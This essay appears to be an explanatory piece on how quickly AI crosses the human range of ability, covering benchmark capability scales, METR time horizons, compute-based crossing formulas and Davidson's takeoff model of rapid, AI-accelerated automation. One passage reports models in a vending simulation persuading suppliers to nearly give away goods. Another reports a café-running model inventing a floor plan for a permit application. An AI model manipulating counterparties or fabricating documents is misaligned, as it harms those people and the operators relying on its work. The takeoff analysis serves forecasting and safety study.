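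The choice of tasks also affects any test of Yudkowsky's claim that AI will spend far longer below the human range than inside it. Chess and StarCraft programs spent almost no time below it, and draughts programs spent about five years there. A human beginner at chess knows little more than the rules, which a program needs in order to play at all, so a program can hardly play worse than a beginner. People start to recognise objects in infancy, so even an untrained adult is hard for a program to match on ImageNet. Programs took at least 14 years to reach that level, counting from an image classifier of 1998, and then three years to cross the human range.

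## How long have language models taken to go from average to expert?

Language models took two to three years to go from average human to specialist performance on written tests of technical and scientific knowledge. Programs took about as long on ImageNet, but 49 years in chess. On long projects without supervision, the same language models still fall short of a competent professional, so nobody can say how long it takes to go from average to expert in that kind of work.

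### Human groups on the capability scale

The estimate of two to three years comes from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which in 2026 added groups of people to the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The scale depends on a formula for the score a test-taker should get on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the test-taker's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A test-taker whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a test-taker whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one whose capability is two units above it should score 88%. Different models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, so a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together.

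The Lab treated each group of people as another model, using scores from published studies.

| Group | Capability | One of the scores behind it | When models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Online crowd workers, 34.5% on MMLU | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | PhD-level scientists outside their field, 22% on GPQA Diamond | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | PhD-level scientists in their own field, 81% on GPQA Diamond | 2025 |
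| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Teams of mathematicians, 35% on FrontierMath | not yet in early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | A three-time Olympiad gold medallist, 90% on MATH | October 2027 (forecast) |

If the forecast is right, language models will take about five years to go from the level of the average human to that of the top performer. The Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for when they will match the top performer, which looks too narrow. The strongest model in its data, GPT-5, scored 2.81 in August 2025, so capability would have to grow by about 0.8 units a year to meet the forecast. Ho's team measured growth of 0.55 units a year, and at that rate models would match the top performer in autumn 2028.

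Most groups also have only two to four human scores, and some of those come from one person. The skilled generalist's 40% on MATH, for example, comes from one computer science student. The student and the gold medallist answered questions of every difficulty, but the Lab recorded their overall scores as scores on the hardest level, where both would probably have done worse. In its next study, the Lab moved the gold medallist from "top performer" to "domain expert".

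Small changes in the fit can move a date by a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, above the skilled generalist's 1.54. On those numbers, models passed that level in March 2023 instead of early 2024.

The Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, the average human scored higher than the domain expert. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense questions that are hard for models, and specialists on hard science. The scale measures difficulty for AI, so ordinary people got a lot of credit for answering questions that people find easy.

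One reader objected that models can't have passed average people and experts in any ordinary sense, since both groups are still employable. The Lab partly agrees, warning that a model that matches an expert's benchmark score may still be unable to replace the expert, whose work also involves ambiguity, other people and long stretches of revision.

### The strongest models of 2026

The Lab's first study stops at GPT-5, but the ECI uses the same method and covers newer models. Epoch AI sets the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ho's team gave these two models capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit of capability is worth 20/0.84, or about 24 ECI points:

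ECI = 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

The formula predicts 146.7 for both OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists o3 at 146.8 and Grok 4 at 147.4, so the conversion works well for models in the original study.

The estimate is less certain for people, because the Lab's fit gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.81 instead of 2.65. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays at 1.81, one unit corresponds to only 20 points. The table shows both versions, which are calculated from the published figures and are not results from either study.

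| Group | ECI, using 2.65 for GPT-5 | ECI, using 2.81 for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 100 | 105 |
| Skilled generalist | 124 | 125 |
| Domain expert | 147 | 145 |
| Committee of domain experts | 158 | 153 |
| Top performer | 195 | 184 |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has an ECI of 167. By this arithmetic, it is 9 to 14 points above the committee and 17 to 28 points below the top performer. If the best models keep gaining about 15 points a year, as they have been, they would match the top performer between late 2027 and mid-2028. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 2026, so the strongest models may be slightly closer to the top performer.

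### Crossing times in single fields

Tests of single subjects give similar crossing times, without any need to combine benchmarks.

| Field and test | Low human level | Passed | High human level | Passed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Crowd workers, 34.5% | 2020 | Estimate for experts, 89.8% | 2023 | 3 |
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | One computer science student, 40% | 2022 | Olympiad gold medallist, 90% | 2024 | 2 |
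| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Scientists outside their field, 22% | 2023 | Scientists in their field, 70% or 81% | 2024–25 | 1–2 |
| Competitive programming | Median entrant in online contests | 2022 | Best team at the university world finals | 2025 | 3 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | Not tested | – | Experienced professionals | 2025–26 | – |

In mathematics, Google's Minerva scored about 50% on the MATH benchmark in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in 2024. MATH is graded only on final answers. If expert level means a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, models took three years, reaching it in 2025. In programming, DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the entrants in online contests in 2022. Three years later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the university world finals, one more than the best student team. The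 median entrant in such online contests is a much better programmer than the average adult, so those three years of progress started from well above average ability.

The low level for GPQA Diamond is a poor baseline because any model can pass it by guessing. Scientists outside their field scored 22%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, partly because the test's makers kept questions that most non-experts had got wrong. By August 2026 the best model scored 94.6%, well above either figure for specialists.

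GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work, with tasks from 44 occupations. Judges compare a model's work with that of an experienced professional. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the best models won about 40% of these comparisons in September 2025. By July 2026, the judges preferred the professional's work to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. However, the judges were people in 2025 and AI systems in 2026. Wiblin is confident that the models have improved a lot, because less than a year earlier AI judges had also preferred the professionals' work, but human judges might be less impressed. The tasks are also well defined, and doing each one well is different from doing the whole job.

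Computer science students who didn't know the software scored 72.4% on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the model, but on OSWorld 2.0. Because the tests differ, the two figures don't show that Astra has just caught up with the students.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids the need to choose a human score. These are its estimates for a 50% success rate, from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and later updates:

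| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about eight times in three years. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with growth of more than 250-fold. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so we can't tell from its record how much further the newest models have gone.

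Ho's team found a formula that connects the time horizon to capability:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This fits the models METR had tested fairly well (R² of 0.85). Applied to the human groups' capabilities, it gives 5 seconds for the average human, 3 minutes for the skilled generalist, 2 hours for the domain expert, 10 hours for the committee, and about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, for the top performer.

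These figures describe the tasks that a model could do if it had the same test scores as the people. They are obviously wrong for the people themselves, since anyone can do a task that takes longer than five seconds. A model that matched a specialist on tests in 2025 could complete tasks of about two hours, while specialists routinely complete months-long projects. Models therefore reached expert level on tests long before they could do experts' longer work.

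Wiblin gives several reasons to interpret even these horizons cautiously. METR's tasks are clearly specified problems in software, machine learning and computer security, which may be what AI does best. Developers can check such work automatically and reward a model for success, and they have strong commercial reasons to make models better at it. Software engineering is also only one part of AI research, so a long horizon doesn't mean models can do the rest.

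The people timed on these tasks were also new to the code. Someone who worked with it every day might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. If that were true of every task, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to about an hour and a half. With the horizon doubling every four months, models would then take just over a year longer to match an experienced employee, but their rate of improvement would be the same.

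The 50% success rate is a more serious limit. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model always succeeds on about a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes succeeds on another third and never succeeds on the rest. Repeated attempts help with the middle third, but a company trying to replace its staff would still need people for the tasks the model never completes.

### Work that models still do badly

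Several experiments have given models a whole business or project to run. In one of them, Vending-Bench 2, a model gets $500 and manages a simulated vending machine. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $10,000 by July 2026, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. The benchmark's makers think a good human player could make more than $60,000, a gap that another year of tenfold growth would close. However, the best strategy is rather odd and includes persuading suppliers to almost give their goods away. Some recent models did worse because their developers had trained them to be more ethical.

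Andon Labs has put models in charge of two real businesses. The model running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The other business, a shop in San Francisco, saw its balance fall from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Wiblin thinks the shop's model is decent at daily operations but does almost no long-term strategic planning.

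Many human owners lose money too, and most new cafés eventually close. Nobody gave a person the same premises and budget, so these experiments can't show where the models fall in the human range. But the models did make mistakes that a competent manager would rarely make.

AI Village, a project that gives groups of models real-world goals, has had modest results. Its models raised $2,000 for charity and organised a park event that 23 people attended. On AA-Briefcase, which sets about a month's work in fields such as product management, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. Wiblin thinks models are getting better at messy work like this, but he knows of no test that could show whether the gap between their performance on messy and clean tasks is narrowing.

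Self-driving has taken longer than its promoters expected. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was about a year away. This is better evidence about Musk's forecasts than about progress in self-driving, since driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* could not give a crossing time for manual dexterity.

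### Why a single date is misleading

In people, abilities tend to come in a predictable order. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can also answer a simple question about where objects are in a room, but a model may manage only the chemistry problem. Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. The same model could write computer code and write in dozens of languages. Expertium concludes that people and AI can't share a one-dimensional scale.

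Readers objected that a language model processes text in pieces that don't match words, so counting words may be harder for it than for a person. One reader gave the task to o3, a newer model, and it succeeded. He expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case one line would describe the overall change quite well. Expertium replied that one line would still describe the change poorly, even if it happened that fast.

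The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to solve this problem in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (late August 2026). The study scores each model and human group on four abilities instead of one, and gives each benchmark its own mix of the four.

| Ability | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | – |
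| Long tasks with tools | About level with the skilled generalist | Above the committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Above the average human, below the domain expert | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, since nobody has run these tests on them | – |

The science result depends on how much the tests favor broad knowledge. Chemists with PhDs got 43% on one set of chemistry questions, while the best model got 81%. The questions cover the whole field, and a chemist knows only one part of it well, so a model with a huge memory has an advantage. On this ability, every model since 2023 is above every human group, so there would be almost no crossing from average to expert to measure.

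The forecasts for the other abilities are fragile. The data contain only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so the Lab had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of its ten runs gave different answers from the other six. In those four, the best models were still below the average human on abstract puzzles but would soon pass every human group on long tasks with tools. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well.

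Models may also have seen test questions during training, which can make their rise from average to expert look faster than it was. Suppose an average person scores 40% on a new test and experts score 70%. Models that start at 40% and improve by 10 percentage points a year would take three years to match the experts. But suppose 30% of the questions have leaked into the training data after two years. A model that could otherwise answer 60% of the test now gets all the leaked questions right and 60% of the rest. It scores 30% + 0.7 × 60%, or 72%, and passes the experts a year early.

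Leaked test problems do raise scores, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. In February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, during training. It also found that many of the problems it audited had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, which lowers scores and makes progress from average to expert look slower. Leaks can't explain the growth in business results on Vending-Bench 2, which has no list of answers to memorise.

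### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user on X wrote that Yudkowsky's chart, with its tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but defended the general idea. He wrote that AI had spent less than 7% of its 75-year history in the gap, and had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the matter.

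Seven per cent of 75 years is just over five years, which puts the start at about the time of GPT-3. That is short compared with the decades AI spent below the human range, as his chart implied, but far longer than the month or so he had once imagined. Years may also be a poor measure of the distance. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3's, so much more effort went into those five years than into five years in the 1970s.

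Some people who discussed the exchange thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much. They read the chart as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, which the progress of language models can't refute. Yudkowsky replied that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from one apparent level to the other, and that he hadn't been referring to the room above Einstein.

Others argued that language models are a special case. They argued that training on human text quickly brings these models to roughly ordinary human performance, but that progress then slows because text by outstanding people is much scarcer. They said a different kind of AI might still cross the range in one jump. A critic pointed out that measures such as the time horizon show no slowdown after the early gains from human text, and if anything show faster growth. METR's later figures support the critic on this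 point, but they don't test the claim about a different kind of AI.

A related reply was that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. On this view, AI crosses the human range slowly because added knowledge improves performance less than added intelligence does. Small differences between brains could still separate ordinary people from geniuses. This view is hard to test because nobody can measure a model's intelligence separately from its knowledge.

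Another participant doubted that AI had reached even the bottom of the human range, since in many professions it could not yet replace the worst practitioner. Therapy and tutoring were possible exceptions. If the bottom of the range is a person who can hold down a job, the café in Stockholm suggests that AI has barely begun to move from there toward expert performance.

### Harth's case for a longer road

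In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Rafael Harth (2025) argues that the chart was roughly right about one part of intelligence but wrong about intelligence as a whole. He divides thinking into generating thoughts, which is unconscious, and assessing them, which is deliberate. He says language models became superhuman at generating thoughts within a few years but have no separate part for assessing them, and that models look closer to experts than they are because most tests mainly measure how well they generate thoughts.

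Assessment matters most in sequential reasoning, where each step depends on the one before and one mistake can ruin the result. Harth tested this with a puzzle about seven cards in a circle. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning but usually still got the answer wrong. By early 2025, DeepSeek's models and o3 checked their conclusions and tried again when they found an error.

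Harth estimated that these models could reliably complete about four steps, while expert research can take hundreds or thousands. He admitted that he had made the numbers up. He expected models to gain perhaps one more step every so many months, and guessed that AGI, meaning AI that can match people at such work, was about 15 years away.

A commenter objected that the length of tasks that models could handle was doubling every four to six months. Seven doublings would raise that length in mathematics from 30 minutes to 64 hours, which would take three and a half years at the slower rate. Harth answered that he didn't expect the length to double at any fixed interval, because the difficulty of an argument should grow exponentially with its length.

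On METR's tasks, the commenter has been right so far. The horizon went from about one hour in February 2025 to at least 16 hours in March 2026, which is four doublings in 13 months. Results in mathematics also count against Harth's forecast. Wiblin describes how, in May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The model listed possible approaches and tried them one after another until one succeeded, which took a long chain of reasoning and a great deal of checking.

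Harth had a second argument, which these results don't refute. He thought models would have more trouble when nobody can easily check whether a step is right, and most trouble when they have to invent a new concept to make progress. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, and mathematicians can check a proof. The OpenAI model also built its proof entirely from existing mathematics, though it combined the ideas in a way specialists had missed. Business strategy is much harder to check, and the models running the café and the shop were weak at it, as Harth would have predicted.

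Harth also said his view could be mostly confirmed or refuted within two or three years, which means by early 2028. He wrote that if sequential reasoning were a single trick, models might go from four steps to a thousand in two years. The results since then look more like that jump than like gaining one step at a time, at least where a computer or a mathematician can check the answer.

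## Why does the passage take decades in some fields and a few years in others?

The crossing times collected by AI Impacts (2020) run from 3 years for ImageNet to about 50 for chess. A crossing can take a long time because the human range is wide, programs improve slowly, or both. A short formula separates the two causes.

Let W be the factor by which effective compute must grow to take AI from the low end of the human range to the high end. Suppose that compute grows c-fold a year and that better software makes it s times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of c × s a year, and after T years it is (c × s)ᵀ times as large. The crossing is complete when that equals W. Taking logarithms gives:

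crossing time = log W / (log c + log s)

For example, if W is 1,000 and each year compute grows fivefold and software threefold, the crossing takes log 1,000 / log 15, or 2.6 years. If W is a million, the crossing takes only twice as long.

Compute and software enter the formula in the same way. Grace suggested that general AI might progress differently from chess and Go programs, because hardware may have driven most of the progress in those games while better algorithms or more data drive general AI. By the formula, this difference matters only if it changes the total rate.

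The split between software and hardware matters much more if one of them stops advancing. If compute stops growing and software continues at the same pace, the crossing time is divided by software's share of progress. At current rates that share is between about 41% and 59%, so the crossing would take 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. Software progress would probably slow too, since some improvements need larger training runs, and the crossing would then take even longer.

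### Chess

No study has measured W for chess. Grace estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points, which would make the human range 35 to 70 doublings wide. Programs took about 49 years to cross that range by AI Impacts' dates, so effective compute doubled every 0.7 to 1.4 years.

According to Thompson and colleagues, the computing power that chess programs used grew 38% a year, or about 23 doublings in 49 years. Software must have supplied the other 12 to 47 doublings, which is 34% to 67% of the total. That share is similar to the one measured in direct experiments on chess programs.

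Thompson and colleagues' own estimates give a slightly wider range for W. Their main analysis implies 73 points per doubling, which makes W 29 doublings. Their analysis of changes implies 28 points per doubling, which makes W 74 doublings.

These calculations assume that every doubling adds the same number of points. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found evidence for this in two simpler board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes using the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns a game by playing against itself. Playing strength grew as a power of training compute. Elo ratings are proportional to the logarithm of strength, so each doubling of compute adds a constant number of points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found the same pattern, at least in part, in draughts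 and the African game Oware.

Chess programs don't fit the pattern nearly as well. Hippke's figures in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* show Stockfish 8 climbing from 1903 to 3302 in 12 doublings, an average of 117 points each. Most of the gain came early, with Stockfish needing between four and five doublings to go from 1903, the level of a strong amateur, to the best human rating. At Grace's rates, the same climb would take 16 to 33 doublings. Hippke's figures may exaggerate the gains because Stockfish was playing against itself, but the gap is large. In the discussion below the post, Hippke added that another program, Houdini 3, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move, while Stockfish's gains fell below 70 points at about one million.

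W therefore depends on the program as well as the game. A modern program on a slow computer can cross much of the human range with a modest increase in compute, while the programs of the 1970s needed an enormous increase.

### Language models, photographs and Go

Language models went from average to specialist performance on written tests in about three years, from late 2022 to 2025. Effective compute grew perhaps 12-fold a year if compute grew fourfold and software threefold, or 50-fold if compute grew fivefold and software tenfold. Over three years, those rates compound to about 1,700-fold and 125,000-fold, so W is three to five orders of magnitude, or 11 to 17 doublings.

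This calculation derives W from the crossing time, so W can't independently explain that time. The capability scale provides a partial check. It puts the average human at 0.55 and the domain expert at 2.54, and in Meta's Llama models each additional unit of capability took about 380 times as much compute. The gap of 1.99 units therefore requires about 140,000 times as much compute, close to the top of the range. However, the estimate is about 10,000 times using only the Llama 2 models and about 500 million times using only the Llama 3.1 models, and the human scores are also uncertain.

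According to an earlier estimate, the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months. If training compute also grew 4.4-fold a year, the average for notable models, effective compute grew 11-fold a year. Three years of that growth gives a W of about 1,400 for ImageNet.

| Human range | Crossing time | Growth of effective compute per year | W, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, beginner to best human | 49 years | 1.6× to 2.7× | 35–70 |
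| Chess, professional to best human | 16 years | 1.6× to 2.7× | 11–23 |
| ImageNet, untrained to trained person | 3 years | 11× | 10 |
| Language models, average to domain expert | 3 years | 12× to 50× | 11–17 |

The full range in chess looks two to six times as wide as the range on written tests, and language models went through 2.5 to 8 times as many doublings a year as chess programs did. Both differences helped make chess take so much longer. If we count only the part of the chess range from professional level up, it is about as wide as the range for language models, and nearly all of the difference in time comes from the rate of progress.

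The comparison is loose because the chess doublings are in compute used during play, while the others are in compute used for training. Doubling the compute a program uses during play may not improve its performance as much as doubling its training compute.

In an online discussion of these crossing times, one participant guessed that an average person could reach a few amateur dan in Go with enough practice. That would leave about ten stones between an unusually weak but well-trained player and the best in the world. He also guessed that, near AlphaZero's strength, doubling the size of the network is worth about one stone. On these guesses, the range among trained players corresponds to ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in network size.

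Larger networks usually need more training as well, so training compute would grow by a factor of more than a thousand. Still, the estimate suggests how much of the time Go programs took to cross the human range reflects practice. Programs gained about one stone a year, so ten stones would have taken a decade, while the whole range from beginner to champion took more than 30 years.

### Effort, examples and the choice of test

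Programs sometimes cross the range quickly because someone suddenly puts far more effort into the problem. In the formula, a one-off jump in effective compute by a factor of J leaves a factor of W/J to cover at the usual rate. If W is 1,000 and effective compute doubles every year, the crossing takes ten years, but a 100-fold jump cuts that to a little over three.

AlphaGo's developers used far more hardware than earlier Go projects had. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue had in chess. The participant who made the Go estimate thought this extra effort explained most of AlphaGo's rapid progress at the end. He expected a smaller speedup of this kind with general AI, because investment would already be high by the time a system reached average human ability.

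Investment in language models was already high in 2023, and it kept growing. Anthropic's annual spending on compute rose about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. Language models have had short crossing times partly because spending grew so fast, and it can't keep growing at that rate for long. If spending on the largest training runs levelled off, their compute would grow only as fast as operations per dollar, about 1.3-fold a year. The next crossing of the same width would then take 1.5 to 2 times as long, even if software progress didn't slow.

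Learning from human examples could also explain some of the difference. Language models learn from text people wrote and ImageNet programs from photographs people labelled, whereas most chess programs calculated ahead using rules from their programmers. But AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, and ImageNet programs kept improving after they passed the trained annotator. Examples therefore probably help most in reaching the human range and crossing its lower part.

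Many jobs also combine skills that AI acquires at different times. Grace argues that if each skill improves gradually, general performance is unlikely to improve much faster. Suppose a job needs ten skills, AI reaches the bottom of the human range in one more skill each year, and it takes five years to cross each range. If performance depends on the average skill, AI takes 14 years to cross the human range for the whole job. If performance depends on the weakest skill, AI looks incompetent for nine years and then crosses in five. Neither crossing is faster than the five years for a single skill. The second case might still surprise people, because AI would be superhuman at several parts of the job before it could do the job at all.

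The choice of test can add as much to the distance AI must cover as the whole range from average to expert human performance. A model that matched specialists on written tests could complete tasks that take people about two hours. Extending that to two months of full-time work would take about 80,000 times as much effective compute, according to the relationship that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found between compute and time horizon. That is 16 doublings, or three to four years if effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. The estimate relies on an exponent measured in only two families of models, and it assumes the relationship holds for tasks far longer than any METR has tested.

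### If software is the limit

Shulman and Sandberg used the distinction between software and hardware to forecast how quickly AI would move beyond human level. Sandberg's summary of their argument, *Why early singularities are softer*, compares two cases.

If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They won't be able to run many more copies, so further progress will depend on how fast available computing power grows. If software is the limit, computers keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find them, developers can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a larger or faster version. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that there might be enough hardware to run such an AI at far more than human speed.

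Suppose the software arrives ten years after the hardware is good enough. If computation per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, the same budget then buys about 14 times the computation the AI needs. If we instead count the total computing power of all AI chips sold, which has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the surplus is about 9,500-fold. The surplus therefore depends heavily on whether "hardware" means better chips or more of them.

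Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect human-level AI to arrive early and gradually, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and suddenly. They found it hard to make a coherent case for a late, gradual arrival. They leaned towards software as the limit, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold without an equally large improvement in AI. They suspected that ideas and experiments have to come one after another, so 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten.

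Language models have so far looked more like the hardware-limited case. Their developers have kept increasing the size of training runs along with their budgets, so they have had little chance to build up a large surplus of unused hardware. This is some reason to expect the gradual version, but it assumes that developers who can barely afford to train an AI can't afford to run many copies of it. That assumption is doubtful for systems that take far more compute to train than to run.

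### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also divides a distance by a speed, but he lets AI increase the speed along the way. He estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year. The median in his simulations is about three years.

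This is a different range from mediocre to expert. Davidson counts how many tasks AI can do, so his distance reflects how much harder some tasks are than others. He defines it as the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI for all the tasks and for the first 20%. His best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is indirect:

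- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which makes it about five orders of magnitude.
- A 10% larger human brain goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might have 120 more. If a model ten times as large takes 100 times as much compute to train, the distance is about two orders of magnitude. This relies on the same weak correlation between brain size and intelligence as Grace's chess calculation.
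- AI might learn the easiest tasks from problems that take ten seconds but need month-long problems to learn the hardest. In that case the distance is more than five orders of magnitude.

Davidson then estimates the speed, starting with what people would achieve without help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because developers can use a rising share of the world's chips for a single run. Once they can't raise that share, growth falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At these rates, effective compute takes roughly eight years to grow by four orders of magnitude. Modelling investment and its bottlenecks more carefully raises the estimate to 12 years.

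Help from AI lowers it to five. If AI performs half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. Output can rise further if AI does much more of its half than people did, until the tasks that still need people hold everything up. For a share x of automated tasks, Davidson's formula puts the increase between these two limits:

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

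Automating 20% of tasks raises output 1.25- to 2-fold, and automating 75% raises it 4- to 64-fold. The upper figures are roughly the lower ones cubed, and the exponent of three comes from Davidson's guess about how much the unautomated tasks limit the rest, using the same kind of formula as the debate over compute bottlenecks. Faster research improves chips and software, which lets AI automate more tasks.

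Finally, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different values for each assumption. He excluded combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This reduced the median distance to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median time to about four years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work cut the median time further, to three years. The middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

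The most important assumption is how much compute it would take to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Lowering the median estimate from 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, both with 2020 methods, cuts the median transition time from 2.9 years to 1.7. With a smaller total, the gap between the compute needed for the first 20% of tasks and for the last can't be as large, and developers still have room to raise the share of chips they use for one run. The size of that gap is the second most important assumption. A larger gap slows the transition, but if the total requirement stays the same, it also brings full automation sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and speeds up research.

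Some of Davidson's speeds now look too low. He assumed that software efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, which he called conservative, while common estimates for language models imply a doubling every four to eight months. Effective compute has recently grown 15- to 50-fold a year. At that rate, four orders of magnitude would take 2.4 to 3.4 years, even if AI gave researchers no more help than it does now. Davidson's median is therefore easier to reach than it was in 2023, provided that his guess of four orders of magnitude is right and the spending boom lasts long enough.

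The model also has no separate input for data or training environments, ignores delays in putting AI to use, and assumes that progress is continuous and needs no fundamentally new approach. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance of a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. After adjusting for these problems, he kept a median of three years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years. A later review of his post about the work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best". *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* examines the software feedback in more detail but leaves out the growth in hardware and spending that Davidson included.

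A gradual transition in this model can still be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but dangerously steep. Davidson's figures also weaken Shulman and Sandberg's case for a gentle transition when hardware is the limit. His best guesses imply that developers with just enough compute to train AI that does every cognitive task would have enough to run about ten trillion copies of it. He expected that AI far better than people at nearly everything would follow within a year.
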